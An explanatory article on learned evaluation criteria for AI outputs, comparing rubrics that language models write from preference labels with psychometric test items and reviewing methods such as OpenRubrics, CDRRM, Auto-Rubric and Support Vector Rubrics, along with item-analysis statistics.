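# Learned Evaluation Criteria as Test Items and the Risk of Rationalizing Labels

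## What are learned evaluation criteria, and in what sense are they test items?

Learned evaluation criteria are short written standards for assessing the output of AI systems. A typical one is "cites a source for each figure". A language model writes them, often in large numbers, and researchers keep or drop them based on data. A language model also acts as the judge, using the remaining criteria to score or compare responses. Experts still write such standards by hand for some purposes, but their time is expensive and training a model can take tens of thousands of prompts.

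The data are usually preference pairs. Each pair holds two responses to one prompt and a preference label, which records which response a person or a model chose. The criterion writer reads both responses, learns which one won, and states what sets the winner apart. Test makers do something similar when they try out draft questions on a sample of examinees and keep the ones that strong examinees get right and weak examinees get wrong. Several research groups now treat criteria as test items in the literal, statistical sense. But a person or language model that already knows which response won can nearly always find something to say in its favour.

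### An example

Suppose a user writes, "Explain to a ten-year-old why we have seasons." Answer A is one short paragraph that gives the tilt of the Earth's axis as the cause and suggests trying it out with a lamp and an orange. Answer B has five paragraphs under cheerful headings and wrongly says that summer comes when the Earth moves closer to the sun. An annotator picks A, which makes A the chosen response, B the rejected response, and "A over B" the label.

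Nothing in the label reveals why the annotator picked A. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, make this their starting point: each entry in a preference dataset records a choice and leaves out the rationale. A model that has to supply the rationale might write three criteria:

1. The response attributes the seasons to the tilt of the Earth's axis and not to distance from the sun.
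2. The response offers a comparison that a child can picture or try out.
3. The response keeps to a single short paragraph.

Together they form a rubric, a set of criteria (with or without weights) that a judge uses to score a response. A passes all three and B fails all three, so each criterion agrees with the label. But they are not equally good reasons for preferring A. The first is surely a large part of why A is better, and the second is plausible. The third might matter for a ten-year-old, or it might just be one of the many ways these two answers happened to differ, and one pair is not enough to tell which.

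### What criteria are for

Some tasks can be checked directly, such as by running a program's tests or verifying a sum. There is no such check for an explanation of the seasons, a legal memo or a piece of medical advice. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) observe in *PReMISE* that the standard substitute for writing, dialogue and other open-ended tasks is a judge with a written rubric. They add that the same judge with two different rubrics amounts to two different evaluators, so the wording of the criteria matters a good deal.

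Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the idea to educational measurement. They distinguish holistic rubrics, which give one overall verdict, from analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions separately, and atomic rubrics, which reduce each criterion to a yes-or-no question. The seasons rubric is atomic. In *Autorubric*, an open-source evaluation framework (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), the judge receives each criterion in a separate call, so a good impression on one criterion is less likely to affect the verdict on the next.

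The most familiar use of evaluation criteria is in benchmarks. For *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning in finance and law, experts wrote criteria for each prompt and gave each criterion a nonzero integer weight from −10 to 10. Independent experts then reviewed the rubrics, and agreement on the criteria's validity was 93.9%.

Criteria also serve as a reward signal in reinforcement learning, where a model produces many responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out the simplest version. If criterion *j* has weight *w<sub>j</sub>*, and *c<sub>j</sub>* is 1 when the response passes and 0 when it fails, then

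reward = Σ *w<sub>j</sub>c<sub>j</sub>* / Σ *w<sub>j</sub>*

Gunjal and colleagues gave "essential" criteria a weight of 1.0, "important" ones 0.7 and "optional" ones 0.3. If the three seasons criteria carry those weights in order, a response that names the tilt and offers a comparison but runs to four paragraphs earns 1.7/2.0, or 0.85. They trained a small model on about 20,000 medical prompts, each with 7 to 20 model-written criteria. On HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with physician-written rubrics, their best method scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training on a judge's 1-to-10 rating alone. In that method, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating; the weighted sum did somewhat less well. The approach has since been used in large commercial models. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese family of models, its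 developers replaced conventional reward models, which output a single unexplained score, with rubric-guided training for tasks that are hard to verify.

The remaining use of learned criteria is to explain existing preference labels. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) starts from a dataset of preferences and searches for a short list of principles (the paper's word for criteria) that a language model can use to reconstruct the original labels. Such a list might reveal, for instance, that annotators reward an assertive tone over a truthful answer.

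Criteria reliably give a person something to read and dispute, but they are not necessarily more accurate than plain comparison. *JudgmentBench* (2026) built known quality differences into sets of responses and found that comparative judgments recovered those differences substantially better than the supplied rubrics did, in less than half the annotation time. The paper allows that other rubrics might have done better.

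### From criterion to item

Psychometrics is the science of measuring things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or language proficiency, from people's responses to test items. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) describes how test developers use it in pilot studies to find low-quality items before the real test. The terms carry over to AI evaluation like this:

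| In testing | In AI evaluation | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Item | Criterion | "Attributes the seasons to the tilt of the Earth's axis" |
| Examinee | A response, or the system that wrote it | Answer A |
| Ability | Quality | How good an explanation A is |
| Marker | Judge | The model that decides whether A passes |
| Answer key | Preference label | "A over B" |

In a school exam the item is normally the question, and a criterion would be one line of the mark scheme. For the statistics this makes little difference. Rao and Callison-Burch tested their framework on 1,240 student answers to four college chemistry questions, which human graders had marked against 27 yes-or-no criteria. Each of the 27 lines yields a pass or a fail for every answer to its question, and a table of passes and fails is all that item analysis needs. (The automated marker, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the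 human graders on 78.0% of a held-out set of these decisions, and on 80.7% after seeing five marked examples, so the verdicts in the table contain errors of their own.)

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, make the correspondence exact. Item response theory is a family of models that relate an examinee's ability to the chance of passing each item. In their version, the probability that response *i* passes criterion *j* is

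*P<sub>ij</sub>* = *F*(*a<sub>j</sub>*(*z<sub>i</sub>* − *b<sub>j</sub>*))

Here *z<sub>i</sub>* is the quality of the response, and *F* is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The difficulty *b<sub>j</sub>* is the quality at which a response has a 50% chance of passing. The discrimination *a<sub>j</sub>* sets how steeply the chance rises around that point. The method infers *z<sub>i</sub>*, which is not observed, from the whole pattern of passes and fails.

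The model needs assumptions that can easily fail, as the seasons rubric shows. The first is that all the criteria reflect one shared quality, but an explanation can be accurate and dull. The second is that a better response always has a better chance of passing. That is doubtful for "keeps to a single short paragraph", since a lazy one-line answer passes too. The third is local independence: among responses of equal quality, passing one criterion doesn't change the chance of passing another. But a comparison takes up room, so meeting the second criterion makes the third harder to meet.

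Data can partly test how well real rubrics meet these assumptions. Yazdani and colleagues hid one verdict at a time and predicted it from the response's verdicts on the other criteria. The predictions averaged 65.8% over four datasets, on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is a perfect ranking of the responses on the hidden criterion. The verdicts therefore seem to reflect a common trait, though only modestly. That trait need not be quality, because length alone would produce the same pattern if long answers pass more criteria of every kind.

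Other researchers draw the correspondence differently. In *CalibratedRubric*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) treat whole AI systems as the examinees, so *z* becomes a system's capability across many prompts. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), the items are variants of the judge's prompt, such as a paraphrase or a version with a typing error, and a judge is reliable if all the variants measure the same underlying quality. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) cites studies that apply many-facet Rasch models to AI markers. These models include a term for each marker's severity, which has long been a concern for exam boards that use human markers.

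### Where the comparison strains

The people who write an exam do not sit it, and candidates do not mark their own papers. Clifford and colleagues separate the corresponding roles in AI evaluation into a discoverer that proposes criteria, an annotator that applies each one to each pair, and an executor that combines the results into a decision. In practice, one model may fill all three roles. In *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a model writes a rubric from ranked responses, then uses it to judge the same responses. The rubric is kept if the verdicts match the known labels. If the model is biased towards tidy headings, it can write that bias into a criterion, apply it, and pass the check. DeepSeek's developers go further by having the model in training judge its own responses. They argue that its reasoning ability carries over into its judging and makes the scores robust, but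 a separate judge should still check them.

The same principles can lead to different decisions depending on how they are combined. Clifford and colleagues held a list of principles fixed and compared the decisions of a language model that read the whole list with those of a simple majority vote of the principles. The two methods agreed on only 73.4% of pairs, where random choices would agree on about half. A written rubric therefore leaves a fair amount of the decision to whoever applies it.

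The comparison with test items is also strained by how widely a criterion applies. "Attributes the seasons to the tilt of the Earth's axis" is specific to one prompt, while "Offers a comparison that the reader can picture" could serve for thousands of explanations. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) place both kinds on one scale, which runs from a "constitution", a global list of principles fixed before any input is seen, to a rubric for one particular prompt.

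Prompt-specific criteria seem to work better as rewards than generic ones. Gunjal and colleagues found that using one generic list for every prompt did worse than using criteria written for each prompt, because the generic list missed what the prompt required and the usual ways of getting it wrong. But prompt-specific criteria are much harder to test as items, because so few examinees take each one. In the training runs of Yazdani and colleagues, each prompt gets eight responses at a time, far too few to estimate each criterion's difficulty and discrimination separately, so they train a network to predict both from the text of the prompt and the criterion. Treating systems as the examinees helps, since every system answers every prompt and all the criteria can then share one scale. However, there are rarely many systems to compare, and Chen, Sun and colleagues warn that estimates of individual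 criteria's discrimination are imprecise on small leaderboards. In the extreme case of a single preference pair, there are only two examinees, and anything that A has and B lacks will separate them perfectly.

Reusable criteria avoid this problem because researchers can test them on thousands of pairs. But as Roy and colleagues point out, a mistake in a criterion spreads to every benchmark and training run that uses it.

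A chemistry exam has an answer key that is settled before anyone sits it, but the key for learned criteria is a set of preference labels, which record only which response somebody liked better. These labels can depart from quality by accident, through an annotator's tiredness or a misclick, or systematically, as when annotators favour confident prose. For their science and medical prompts, Liu and colleagues had two reward models rank the responses instead of annotators and took the best and the worst as the pair, so criteria from those pairs explain those models' preferences. *MatrixReward* (2026), another method for training on rubrics, seems designed with this problem in mind. It gives its criterion writer four answers in order of score, with the instruction to treat the ranking as "guidance, not ground truth", but it is less clear how a model could follow that instruction when the ranking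 is the main new information it has.

Criteria can also be written without the key. For *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote criteria from the prompt, without seeing the responses, "to prevent post-hoc bias". On 1,147 difficult pairs, many with a weaker response that looked more impressive, judges using these human criteria matched the human preference 27 percentage points more often than judges using model-written ones. The models also wrote their criteria from the prompt alone, so hindsight does not explain the gap. They were worse at working out what a good answer needed, which is presumably one reason developers show models the winning response.

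### Two hypotheses

One view is that learned criteria track quality. Labels are noisy, but on the whole people choose better responses over worse ones, so a model that looks for what the chosen responses have in common will find features that make responses good. Selection then removes the bad criteria, much as a pilot study removes bad test questions.

The rival view is that the criteria rationalize labels. A model rationalizes a label when it gives a plausible reason for it but would have given an equally plausible reason for the opposite label. Suppose the annotator had clicked on B by mistake. The model might then have written "covers the topic in depth under clear headings" and "keeps a warm, enthusiastic tone". Both sound like sensible criteria for an explanation written for a child. It would have been hard to write a criterion that favoured B's incorrect astronomy, but the model could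 have left the astronomy out.

How well a list of criteria reproduces the labels does not show which of these views is right. Findeis and colleagues describe their lists of principles as a "non-unique" compression of the data, and Clifford and colleagues found that different ways of discovering principles can yield lists that reconstruct the labels equally well but differ substantially in content. At most one of those lists can be the annotators' actual reasons. Consistent marking does not settle the question either. Any two judges will agree on whether an answer is a single short paragraph, but Chen, Sun and colleagues note that an expert may still not endorse a criterion that graders can apply consistently.

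The two hypotheses can also both be true of one criterion. Brevity probably does help a ten-year-old, so "keeps to a single short paragraph" may track quality on the seasons prompt. Across many prompts, however, Roy and colleagues remark that length or brevity may separate the responses in a great many pairs while winning only about half the time. A model that reads such pairs one at a time can credit one winner with being concise and the next with being thorough, and sound reasonable both times.

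## How do AI judges derive criteria from preference labels?

The simplest way to get evaluation criteria is to give a language model the prompt and ask what a good answer would contain. Models tend to reply with criteria such as "clear", "accurate" and "complete", which a nearly good answer usually meets too. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that the problem is the model's aim, not a lack of skill with language. The model describes good responses, but the judge needs criteria that tell two close responses apart.

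On the RubricBench benchmark, GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, served as the judge. It agreed with the human preference 55.2% of the time without a rubric, 59.0% with a rubric it wrote from the prompt, and 83.1% with the human rubric.

*CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a C++ function with the odd name `int_to_mini_romank` to convert numbers to lowercase Roman numerals. Both answers convert the numbers correctly, but one drops the final "k" from the name. Both passed a rubric about correct numerals, syntax errors and test code, and the judge then preferred the one with the wrong name, partly because that name looked more standard. With a rubric that required the exact name, the judge chose correctly. A careful reader of the request could have written that criterion in advance, but it is much easier to think of with the two answers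 side by side.

Developers show a model both responses, usually with the winner marked, and have it write criteria. They then check whether a judge using those criteria picks the same winner.

### Writing criteria from one pair

OpenRubrics, by Liu, Xu and colleagues (a different Liu), is a plain version of this approach. The writer receives the prompt and two responses with the tags "chosen" and "rejected", or a longer list of responses in order of preference. It then works through three steps:

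1. Extract the explicit demands in the prompt, such as a word limit. These become "hard rules".
2. List the specific reasons why the chosen response is superior.
3. Turn each reason into a "principle" that could apply to any topic, with no mention of particular facts, names or events.

The second step assumes that the chosen response is better, and the writer has no way to report that the label looks wrong.

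In the seasons example, the second step might yield "the chosen response correctly names the tilt of the Earth's axis". This can't be a final criterion because it mentions a fact, so the third step might change it to "the response gives a correct scientific explanation". The abstraction makes the criterion easier to reuse but brings back some of the vagueness that the comparison was meant to remove. The rubric writer that Liu, Xu and colleagues trained on these data produced nine criteria for a question about carbon capture as an investment. Five were specific demands from the prompt, such as giving the publication date of a source. The others included clarity, good organization and freedom from factual errors, which would suit almost any question.

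### The consistency filter

The next step is a consistency filter, which tests each rubric on the pair it came from. Let *x* be the prompt, *y*<sup>+</sup> the chosen response, *y*<sup>−</sup> the rejected response and *ℓ* the preference label. If *J* is the verdict of a judge that has read the rubric *R*, then

keep(*R*) = 1 if *J*(*x*, *y*<sup>+</sup>, *y*<sup>−</sup>, *R*) = *ℓ*, and 0 otherwise

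In OpenRubrics, the judge first picks a "gatekeeper", the most important criterion that it can check objectively. It then checks both responses against all the criteria and names a winner. The method section describes one model both writing the criteria and judging the responses, but the list of settings gives GPT-4.1-Mini as the writer and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite as the judge. Using two models from different companies is a somewhat better safeguard because they are less likely to share a quirk.

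The filter removes rubrics that are muddled enough to mislead the judge, but it is otherwise a weak test because a judge can often identify the chosen response without a rubric. Liu, Yan and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did so with 76.4% accuracy, averaged over three benchmarks. On pairs like those, a rubric that had no influence on the judge would still pass about three times out of four.

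The filter also accepts or rejects each rubric as a whole, so a useless criterion can pass alongside a decisive one. This seems to happen often. Liu, Yan and colleagues found that most examples in existing rubric data had at least seven criteria. They randomly deleted some criteria from the training rubrics (between one and three, by their description) and retrained a reward model on the rest. Its validation accuracy was 95.65% before the deletions, and no deletion changed it by more than 0.42 percentage points.

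Liu, Xu and colleagues report no experiment that removes only the filter, so their results don't show how much it improves the final judge. In the nearest comparison, Qwen3-8B averaged 58.9 across their benchmarks when it wrote its own rubrics and judged with them. After they used the filtered data to train one copy of the model to write rubrics and another to judge, the pair averaged 68.5.

Those 9.6 points combine the effects of the labels, the filter and the training. They may also owe a lot to imitation. GPT-4.1-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, the models that produced the training data, scored 71.3 on the same benchmarks when they wrote rubrics and judged with them directly. They had no labels to look at in that test, and they still beat the small model. (Gemini scored 64.9 when it judged without a rubric, so rubrics written without labels can help too.)

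### Profiling each response first

CDRRM (Contrast-Driven Rubric Reward Model) adds a stage before writing the criteria. A model examines one response at a time and chooses which of eight dimensions are relevant, among them factual accuracy, safety and conciseness. For each finding, it records a pass, partial pass or fail, a severity from 0 to 3, a verifiable claim, a quotation from the response as evidence, and the part of the prompt that makes the finding matter. For Answer B in the seasons example, the model would presumably record a severe failure on factual accuracy and quote the sentence about the Earth moving closer to the sun as evidence.

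A model then reads the two profiles together and writes only as many rules as are needed to distinguish the responses. The rules pass through the same consistency filter as in OpenRubrics.

It is less clear whether the rubric writer has access to the label. Liu, Yan and colleagues instruct it not to assume that either answer is better "based on any label". But the output template in the same prompt has an "expected_winner" field filled in with "A", and the writer must explain any mismatch between that field and its rubric's prediction. If the chosen response is always in position A, the template reveals the label.

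The filter's effect depends on whether the rubric writer knows the label. Suppose again that the annotator clicked on B by mistake. A blind writer, working from the profiles, will probably produce a rule about getting the cause of the seasons right. The judge will then pick A, and the filter will discard the rubric because it disagrees with the label, which is good because it removes a mislabelled pair from the data. A writer that knows B won can write about depth and headings instead, and the filter will keep the result. So the filter removes some label errors when the writer is blind, along with some pairs where the label was right and the model was wrong. When the writer knows the label, the filter mostly checks whether the writer justified it well enough to persuade a judge.

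The CDRRM experiments show a large benefit from profiling. Liu, Yan and colleagues compared three versions of the system, all built on Qwen3-8B, on benchmarks of preference pairs. In the "one-step" version, the teacher model wrote the training rubrics directly, without profiles.

| | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rubric | 79.7 | 74.7 | 74.9 | 76.4 |
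| One-step rubric | 86.0 | 75.0 | 75.9 | 79.0 |
| Rubric from profiles | 90.4 | 86.1 | 80.8 | 85.8 |

On RM-Bench, which tests whether judges notice subtle errors and avoid favoring attractive formatting, one-step rubrics added 0.3 points and profiling added another 11.1. Training the rubric writer took little data. It averaged 85.6 with 1,000 examples and 86.0 with 12,000. But the comparison removes the profiling and keeps the filter, so the filter's own contribution is also unknown here. The results are good evidence for examining each response closely before writing a rubric, but much weaker evidence that checking rubrics against labels helps.

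### Propose, evaluate, revise, then pool

OpenRubrics and CDRRM give each preference pair its own rubric. *Auto-Rubric* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that people apply much the same standards from one prompt to the next, so a few dozen pairs should be enough to find those standards.

The method first gives a model a pair of responses and the label showing which one was preferred. The model proposes a rubric, and a judge uses it to compare the two responses. If the judge picks the one that was not preferred, the model gets the failed rubric back and revises it, up to ten times.

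Revision makes rubrics more likely to reproduce the label on the pair they were written for. For HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, the share of rubrics that led to a verdict matching the label rose from 86.1% to 95.8%. For UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the scores, it rose from 93.9% to 99.2%. Xie and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 scores more uniformly than people do, which sounds right. But a model that is shown the label and can keep revising should match it more often even when the label is wrong. If more than 4.2% of the HelpSteer3 labels are wrong, some of the rubrics that passed must support wrong labels.

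This paper comes closest to a real test of label checking. Xie and colleagues compared the full loop with a single attempt and with "blind revision", in which the model revises its rubric without finding out whether the judge reached the right verdict. The resulting criteria then guided a larger judge, Qwen3-32B, on two benchmarks:

| | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single attempt | 79.84 | 86.07 |
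| Blind revision | 81.98 | 85.79 |
| Revision with label check | 82.27 | 88.11 |

The label check raised scores by 0.29 points on RewardBench 2 and 2.32 on RM-Bench. When Xie and colleagues repeated the whole procedure five times with different pairs, the standard deviation of the scores was 0.35 on RewardBench 2 and 0.22 on RM-Bench. The gain on RewardBench 2 could therefore easily be chance, while the gain on RM-Bench looks real. The writer had the labels in all three versions, so the comparison doesn't show what criteria it would have produced without them.

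The loop leaves a large pool of overlapping criteria. To shrink it, the method turns each criterion into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for a set of criteria whose embeddings are as spread out as possible. The measure of spread is the coding rate. For *n* criteria whose embeddings form the columns of a matrix *E*,

*C* = ½ log det(*I* + *E*<sup>T</sup>*E* / (*ε*<sup>2</sup>*n*))

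where *I* is the identity matrix and *ε*, which Xie and colleagues set to 0.5, controls how finely the measure separates similar meanings. With natural logarithms and embeddings of length 1, a single criterion scores 0.80. Adding an exact duplicate leaves the score at 0.80, while adding a criterion with an unrelated meaning raises it to 1.10. The method repeatedly adds whichever criterion raises the score most. It worked through the HelpSteer3 pairs ten at a time and stopped after 70, when new criteria no longer added anything. A model then arranged the survivors under five themes, such as "Clarity & Structured Presentation", with practical tips under each.

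Choosing criteria this way beat choosing them at random by 3.16 points on RewardBench 2 and 1.31 on RM-Bench. However, the coding rate does not depend on the labels, so it favours criteria that differ from one another whether or not they predict preferences on other pairs. An eccentric criterion invented to explain one odd label would differ from the rest of the pool, so this step might well keep it.

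Xie and colleagues do look at how the final themes perform on test pairs, using three measures:

- **Coverage** is the share of test pairs on which a criterion favours one response over the other.
- **Precision** is the share of those pairs on which it favours the chosen response.
- **Contribution** is the accuracy of the full set minus its accuracy without that criterion.

The clarity theme had a coverage of 97.9% and a precision of 65.1%. It contributed 7.1 points, the most of the five themes, compared with 4.4 for factual accuracy. Precision was lowest for strict compliance with the user's requirements (59.2%) and highest for fidelity to the narrative and context (68.2%). All five themes did better than chance, and each improved the full set. These precision figures are far below the 95.8% success rate on the pairs used to write the rubrics. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a single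 broad theme contains less detail than a whole rubric written for one pair, but it does show that success on the original pair is weak evidence of reliability on other pairs.

These measures are calculated after selection, so a theme with low precision stays in the set. They could also serve as a filter if the developers then used fresh pairs for the final evaluation. Xie and colleagues found that their criteria raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-32B over four benchmarks from 82.47% to 86.26%, compared with 83.54% for Inverse Constitutional AI, the earlier method for finding principles. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, the two methods were nearly equal, at 84.60% and 84.45%.

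### A shared bank with learned weights

Support Vector Rubrics goes further in using many pairs to decide which criteria matter. Sun and colleagues trained it on HelpSteer3, which had 36,591 pairs left after they removed overlaps with their test sets. They set aside 5% to monitor progress. A model reads pairs from the rest and proposes criteria that separate the chosen response from the rejected one. The system merges near-duplicates and stores the results in a shared bank, which held roughly 1,000 criteria by the end.

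For each criterion *i*, a judge reads two responses side by side, gives each a pass or a fail, and picks the better one on that criterion. The score *z<sub>i</sub>* combines these verdicts. It starts at 1 if only the first response passes, −1 if only the second does, and 0 if they tie. The judge's preference then adds or subtracts 0.25. The margin between the two responses is

*F* = Σ *α<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) *w<sub>i</sub>* *z<sub>i</sub>*

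Here *α<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) is the criterion's relevance to the prompt, which a small network estimates from the prompt's words, and *w<sub>i</sub>* is the criterion's general importance, which is never negative. A positive *F* favours the first response.

Take the seasons pair, with A first and some invented weights:

| Criterion | *α* | *w* | *z* | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives the correct cause | 0.5 | 2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
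| Covers the topic in depth | 0.3 | 1 | −0.25 | −0.075 |
| Keeps to one short paragraph | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.125 |

The margin is 1.30, so A wins. Training adjusts the relevance network and the weights to minimize the average of log(1 + *e*<sup>−*F*</sup>), computed with the chosen response first, plus a penalty for selecting near-duplicate criteria together. A criterion gains weight if it favours chosen responses across many prompts, and should lose weight if it favours them only half the time.

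The name comes from support vector machines, classifiers in which the examples closest to the boundary between two classes determine where it lies. After fitting the weights, the system collects "support pairs", whose margin is small or negative. For each pair, a model writes a new response that seems plausible but is substantively worse than the chosen one. The criterion writer then uses the support pairs and new responses to add criteria for what the bank has missed. Sun and colleagues ran three rounds of this. After training, the bank is fixed, and the system picks six criteria for each new prompt without looking at the responses.

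On RubricBench this brought GPT-OSS-120B to 82.8%, almost level with the 83.1% it reached with human rubrics. Sun and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method one at a time:

| Change | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 82.8 |
| Ask what makes a good response, not what separates the two | 73.5 |
| Write new criteria from all pairs, not just support pairs | 77.6 |
| Leave out the extra inferior responses | 79.0 |
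| Give the six selected criteria equal weight | 64.3 |

The drop to 73.5% supports the argument for discriminating criteria. But the biggest loss by far came from weighting all criteria equally, which left the system only about five points above the rubrics the judge wrote from the prompt alone. Most of the benefit seems to depend on learning how much each criterion should count, which a model cannot learn from a single pair.

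Focusing on difficult pairs can lead the system to write criteria that justify wrong labels. Suppose the seasons pair is wrongly labelled B over A. The criteria in the table still favour A, so the margin for the response labelled as chosen is −1.30 and the pair becomes a support pair. The better the current criteria are, the more reliably they will sort label errors into this group, and the system then asks a model to write new criteria that explain them. Fitting weights on thousands of pairs should limit the damage, since a bad reason for one label will not predict many others. But the pruning rule offers less protection than it might, because a criterion can stay in the bank for any one of three reasons: it has a high weight, the network often selects it, or it covers enough of the current support pairs.

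The gain was also confined to hard cases. Averaged over the categories of three general benchmarks, the method scored 87.2, compared with 87.0 for GPT-OSS-120B without any rubric. On RubricBench, the method scored about the same as the human rubrics but made different decisions. It was right on 152 pairs where the human rubrics failed, and wrong on 155 where they succeeded. In one of those 155, a user had asked for a polished version of a personal statement, and the learned criteria favoured a neat list of suggestions over the response that rewrote the statement. The bank covered presentation well but had no criterion for whether the response did what the user asked.

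### Rewarding the writer for correct rankings

When a rubric fails the consistency filter, OpenRubrics and CDRRM throw it away. Reinforcement learning can use the same check to change the writer. Suppose a developer wants rubrics for long research reports, where good coverage depends heavily on the query. A generator reads a query and writes a rubric, and a judge uses the rubric to compare two reports that people have already ranked. In the basic version,

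reward(*R*) = 1 if the judge ranks the pair correctly, and 0 otherwise

The generator need not see the reports or the label, because information about the preference reaches it through the reward.

Showing the generator only the query makes it harder to rationalize any particular label. The generator has no information about whether the short report or the long one won, so it has to write criteria that tend to work for queries of that kind. Random errors in the labels should largely average out over training, but a systematic preference would not. If annotators usually favour longer reports, criteria that favour length will receive more reward, and the generator will learn to write them.

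Some developers train the judge as well. Rubric-ARM, a 2026 method from several of the OpenRubrics researchers, uses reinforcement learning to alternately train a model that proposes rubrics and a model that judges with them. Better rubrics should make the judge more accurate, and a more accurate judge should give the rubric model a more useful reward. But the two models could instead learn to use words in ways that differ from their ordinary meanings. For instance, the rubric model might write "thorough" when the judge has learned to treat that word as "long". The reward would not reveal this, since it depends only on whether the final ranking is correct.

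Giving the rubrics to another judge can test whether they depend on conventions that only the original judge has learned. Sun and colleagues tried this on RubricBench, where Rubric-ARM agreed with the human preference on 48.6% of pairs with its own judge and 52.0% with GPT-OSS-120B. Such dependence should have made the second figure lower, but GPT-OSS-120B is a much larger model, and both results are too close to guessing to settle much. The researchers also have a competing method. These results suggest that rewarding correct rankings of training pairs does not guarantee criteria that work on difficult new pairs.

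### How much testing does each criterion get?

Most of the scores above come from benchmark pairs that were not used to write the criteria, so they measure how well a trained rubric writer, or a whole bank of criteria, works on new material. Individual criteria are tested much less strictly before they are accepted. Even Support Vector Rubrics, which uses far more pairs than the other methods, fits its weights on the same training set that its criteria came from.

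| Method | Does the writer see the label? | How many pairs test a criterion? | Are the selection pairs separate from the writing pairs? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenRubrics | Yes | One, as part of a whole rubric | No |
| CDRRM | It has instructions to ignore labels, but the template may reveal the winner | One, as part of a whole rubric | No |
| Auto-Rubric | Yes | One, with up to ten revisions; the pooling step uses no labels | No |
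| Support Vector Rubrics | Yes | Up to about 34,800, through the learned weights | No, though a separate 5% helps decide when to stop |
| Reinforcement learning with a ranking reward (basic version) | Only through the reward | One for each rubric, but many for the generator | No |

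## What does item analysis tell us about a criterion?

After a pilot study, test makers check each item by calculating a few statistics from the table of passes and fails. The same statistics work for criteria and, unlike the consistency filter, can identify a single bad criterion in a rubric. But most of them compare a criterion with the rest of its rubric, so if the whole rubric shares a fault, the faulty criteria can still have excellent statistics.

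### Difficulty and discrimination

Classical item analysis starts with difficulty, the proportion of examinees who pass an item. Despite the name, a higher value means an easier item. A criterion that every response passes has a difficulty of 1.00 and doesn't help rank the responses.

The next statistic is discrimination, or how strongly passing goes with being a better response. The simplest measure is the upper-lower index. Suppose a developer ranks 60 responses by score and calls the top 30 strong and the bottom 30 weak. If 27 of the strong responses and 12 of the weak ones pass a criterion, then

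*D* = 27/30 − 12/30 = 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50

The index runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that weak responses pass more often than strong ones. Difficulty limits how high *D* can go. The criterion above has a difficulty of 39/60, or 0.65. If 57 of the 60 responses had passed, *D* could be at most 0.10, even with all three failures in the weak half.

The index ignores the order of responses within each half. The item-total correlation uses the full ranking by correlating passing (1 or 0) with the total score. But the criterion is part of that total, which inflates the correlation. Test makers therefore often use the item-rest correlation, which leaves the item out of the score.

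Leaving the item out of the total matters a lot for rubrics because they are short. If five criteria are equally difficult and uncorrelated, each still has a correlation of 1/√5, or 0.45, with the total, only because it makes up a fifth of it. Its item-rest correlation would be zero. On long tests the correction hardly matters. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used scores based on at least 61 other items, and leaving out the item changed its main result from 0.230 to 0.231.

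### How a testing programme uses the numbers

Smarter Balanced is a US programme that develops English and mathematics tests for school students. Maeda and Lu (2026), in *Automated item evaluation*, list the results that lead it to reject an item without any manual review:

- The proportion correct is below 0.03.
- The item-total correlation is 0.05 or lower.
- A wrong answer option has a higher item-total correlation than the right one.
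- Two people marking by hand give the same score too rarely (less than 75% of the time for items with two score points, 65% for three and 55% for more).
- On an item with several score levels, students at a higher level do not have higher average ability.

For a yes-or-no criterion, the third rule amounts to rejecting negative discrimination, since the only "wrong option" is to fail.

These thresholds are low. An item with a correlation of 0.06, which is barely a relationship, would pass the second rule. The automatic rules remove only the worst items, and people then review less severe cases, such as items that are too easy or discriminate weakly. Reviewers also reject items for problems that no correlation would reveal, such as confusing scenarios and content that doesn't match the curriculum. Of the 52,759 items that Maeda and Lu studied, the programme had permanently rejected 34%. It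 is unclear how many of those were rejected because of their statistics, since only 19% of the rejected items in the test sample had a usable record of the reason.

### Where a criterion is informative

Difficulty and discrimination both depend on which responses the developer happened to test. A criterion that looks easy among answers from the best models may look hard among answers from small ones. Item response theory tries to separate the criterion from the sample by placing both on one scale. In its two-parameter logistic model, the S-shaped curve for the chance of passing is

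*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*a*(*z* − *b*)</sup>)

As before, *z* is the quality of the response, *a* the discrimination and *b* the difficulty, which is now a level of quality and not a pass rate. The information that the criterion gives about a response is

*I* = *a*²*P*(1 − *P*)

For a response one unit above *b*, if *a* is 1, then *P* is 0.731 and the information is 1 × 0.731 × 0.269, or 0.197. If *a* is 2, then *P* is 0.881 and the information is 4 × 0.881 × 0.119, or 0.420.

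| Distance between *z* and *b* | Information when *a* = 1 | Information when *a* = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.250 | 1.000 |
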